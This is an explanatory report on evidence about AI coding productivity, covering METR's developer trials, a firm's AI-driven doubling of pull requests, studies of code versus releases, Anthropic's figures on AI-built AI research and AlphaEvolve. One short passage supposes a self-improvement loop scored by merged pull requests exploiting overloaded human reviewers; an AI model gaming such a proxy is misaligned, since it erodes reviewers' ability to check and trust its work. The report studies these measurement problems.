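AI coding tools save time only if prompting them and then checking and correcting their code takes less time than writing the code by hand. METR tested this in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, even though the best models at the time could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

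In August 2025, METR started a follow-up with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. It published the early results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

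The change from +19% to −18% does not establish a reversal, because both follow-up intervals include zero and METR regards the data as an unreliable guide to the current effect. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users stayed out of the study. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI.

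Randomisation can't correct for this, because it happens after developers have chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose AI halves the time for 30% of a developer's tasks and saves 4% on the rest, and all tasks take equally long by hand. The true saving is about 18%. If the developer submits only the rest, even a perfectly run trial will find 4%. (The numbers are invented.)

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant to give up AI. Part of the difference between the trials may therefore come from who took part and which tasks they submitted. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

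METR thinks that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, compares METR's overall speedup of about 6% with estimates from 5% to 25% for different kinds of task and developer. One estimate, designed to lean towards high speedups, was 20%. The range seems plausible for the AI tools studied, but it depends on guesses about tasks that nobody submitted.

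Agents also make it harder to record how much time developers spend on each task. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, and it isn't obvious how many minutes to count toward each. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and a design in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

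Time savings do not fully measure the benefit of agents, because some developers told METR that they take on different tasks when they have them. Finishing a low-priority task in a tenth of the time may add little value. METR's May 2026 survey therefore asks about speed and value separately, although METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

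*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The firm measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests (code changes) per engineer per month. It gave the researchers records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

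The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the size of the gain depends on the question:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Merged pull requests per engineer, including those who wrote none | 2.31 times |
| Estimated effect of AI use on one developer, simpler model | 1.72 times |
| The same, allowing for anything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 times |

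The first two rows show what happened between early 2025 and April 2026. The other two are estimates of how much of it was due to AI. They compare the change in each developer's output after they began using the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even this figure may include the effect of enthusiasm. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, while the simplest model gave 42%. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

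There is little sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and output rose by only about 10% when the target was announced. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size check is the weakest, because a model that writes longer code for the same job would also make pull requests bigger. He et al. acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes.

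The quality figures also changed little, but human review became less common, so a merge no longer implied as much human scrutiny. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Since the total volume had roughly tripled, the number that no human reviewed must have risen about ninefold.

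A low revert rate is only modest evidence of good quality, because someone has to notice a defect before they can undo the change. The records didn't cover incidents, defects that nobody fixed, or how hard the code was to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features, but the records didn't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it provides little evidence about slower damage.

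Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Conditions at the company were also unusually good, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could be due to chance.

Other projects show why acceptance is a weak signal when people don't review the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that changes from people with little stake in the code were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, the review rate for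 AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 points lower than for others. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The same analysis still finds less human review where there are more signs of automation.

Overloaded reviewers approve more changes without comment. A self-improvement loop scored by merged pull requests would therefore be judged more leniently as it produced more, and each of those approvals would count as a success.

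### From code to releases and users

Users benefit from a merged change only once it reaches them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers active at the same time as the adopters were probably using AI privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

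| Measure | Relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The data are observational, and people may adopt a tool just when they are about to start a large project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching people on their previous 12 weeks of activity and applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, decide what to release and prepare the release.

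Their model combines the output X of one stage with the human effort H at the next. How far more of one can make up for less of the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. With equal weights, which are my simplification of the model for illustration, output Y is

Y = ( ½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³ )^(−1/3)

When X and H both equal 1, Y is also 1. Doubling X from there while human effort stays the same raises Y by 21%, and making X infinite raises it by only 26% in total. At this elasticity, code is useful only up to the amount that people can handle, and most of the benefit comes from the first doubling.

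All the counts in the table are proxies. A model can write 300 lines where 30 would do, a developer can divide the same work into more commits, and a project can release more often with less in each release. But if each release now contains more improvements, a 30% rise in releases understates the gain. The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 shows how misleading lines of code would be as a measure of delivered software, but it doesn't show that most of the new code is worthless.

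How much people use new apps is closer to the goal than how many are released. Demirer and colleagues studied new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of these marketplaces, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not increased in any of them, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience.

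The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Better apps might not raise total use, since people have only so much time for apps and a better one may just replace another. Demirer and colleagues found little support for the idea that users were at least finding apps that suited them better. Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is the kind the coding assistant in the running example would mostly work on. For that kind of software, the evidence covers code only up to the point where it is merged.

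### A 52-fold speedup in one research task

AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones, so a benchmark gain in AI research could speed up further gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

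Three months later, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. It described the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5.

These two findings are compatible. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Another 52-fold speedup is unlikely in code that engineers have already tuned for months. Comparing models with each other, and with a human on the same task, is more informative than the size of the speedup.

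The task is also only a part of research. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup as

1/( (1 − f) + f/s )

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speedup if that part is 3 times faster | Overall speedup if it is 52 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 4.64 |

Even if half of all research work became 52 times faster, research as a whole would be slightly less than twice as fast. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. Experiments also need computing power, and writing code faster doesn't shorten a long training run.

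A high score on a research task may not mean progress toward the research goal. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was based on how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

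The system card's conclusion is also limited, because a model can speed research up a good deal and still stay below a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, made the related criticism that the report's argument did not account for research accelerating substantially before AI fully automates it.

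### Anthropic's own figures

Nearly all the evidence about research at Anthropic comes from the company itself. Its engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR, in its review, doubts that such surveys produce well-calibrated answers.

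Some of the other figures rely on Claude as the judge. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Because Anthropic had picked the first set of moments for the researchers' mistakes, the 64% figure doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. It is more useful for comparing models, where the figure rose from 51% to 64% in five months.

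One case at Anthropic comes closer to measuring delivered value. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the work. The fall in errors is a better measure of the benefit than the time estimate, because users notice errors whoever fixes them, while the company would probably not have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

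According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's newest figures, from September 2026, show that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company compiled these figures from internal records such as Slack messages.

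The index shows that who does the work is changing rapidly, but it doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and AI reduced that time to zero, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1.35 times. The actual speedup could be higher, because AI also collaborates on most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervision takes time.

### When the score is close to the goal

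Proxy failure is much easier to avoid when the goal itself is easy to measure, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. In a May 2025 white paper, Google DeepMind reported that one evolved program, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The search scored candidate rules in a simulator based on past workloads, and measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results.

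AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. The kernel became 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time. The benchmark gain was more than 20 times the operational gain, but the two are related by simple arithmetic, which Google could check by timing a training run.

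Both figures come from Google itself, but they are more convincing than a count of merged code. The company wanted to reduce idle machines and running time, which the figures measure directly, and the search used workloads much like those the programs would later run on. A kernel that gives correct results in less time is useful however the search found it, whereas a patch may pass its tests and still be unacceptable to any maintainer.
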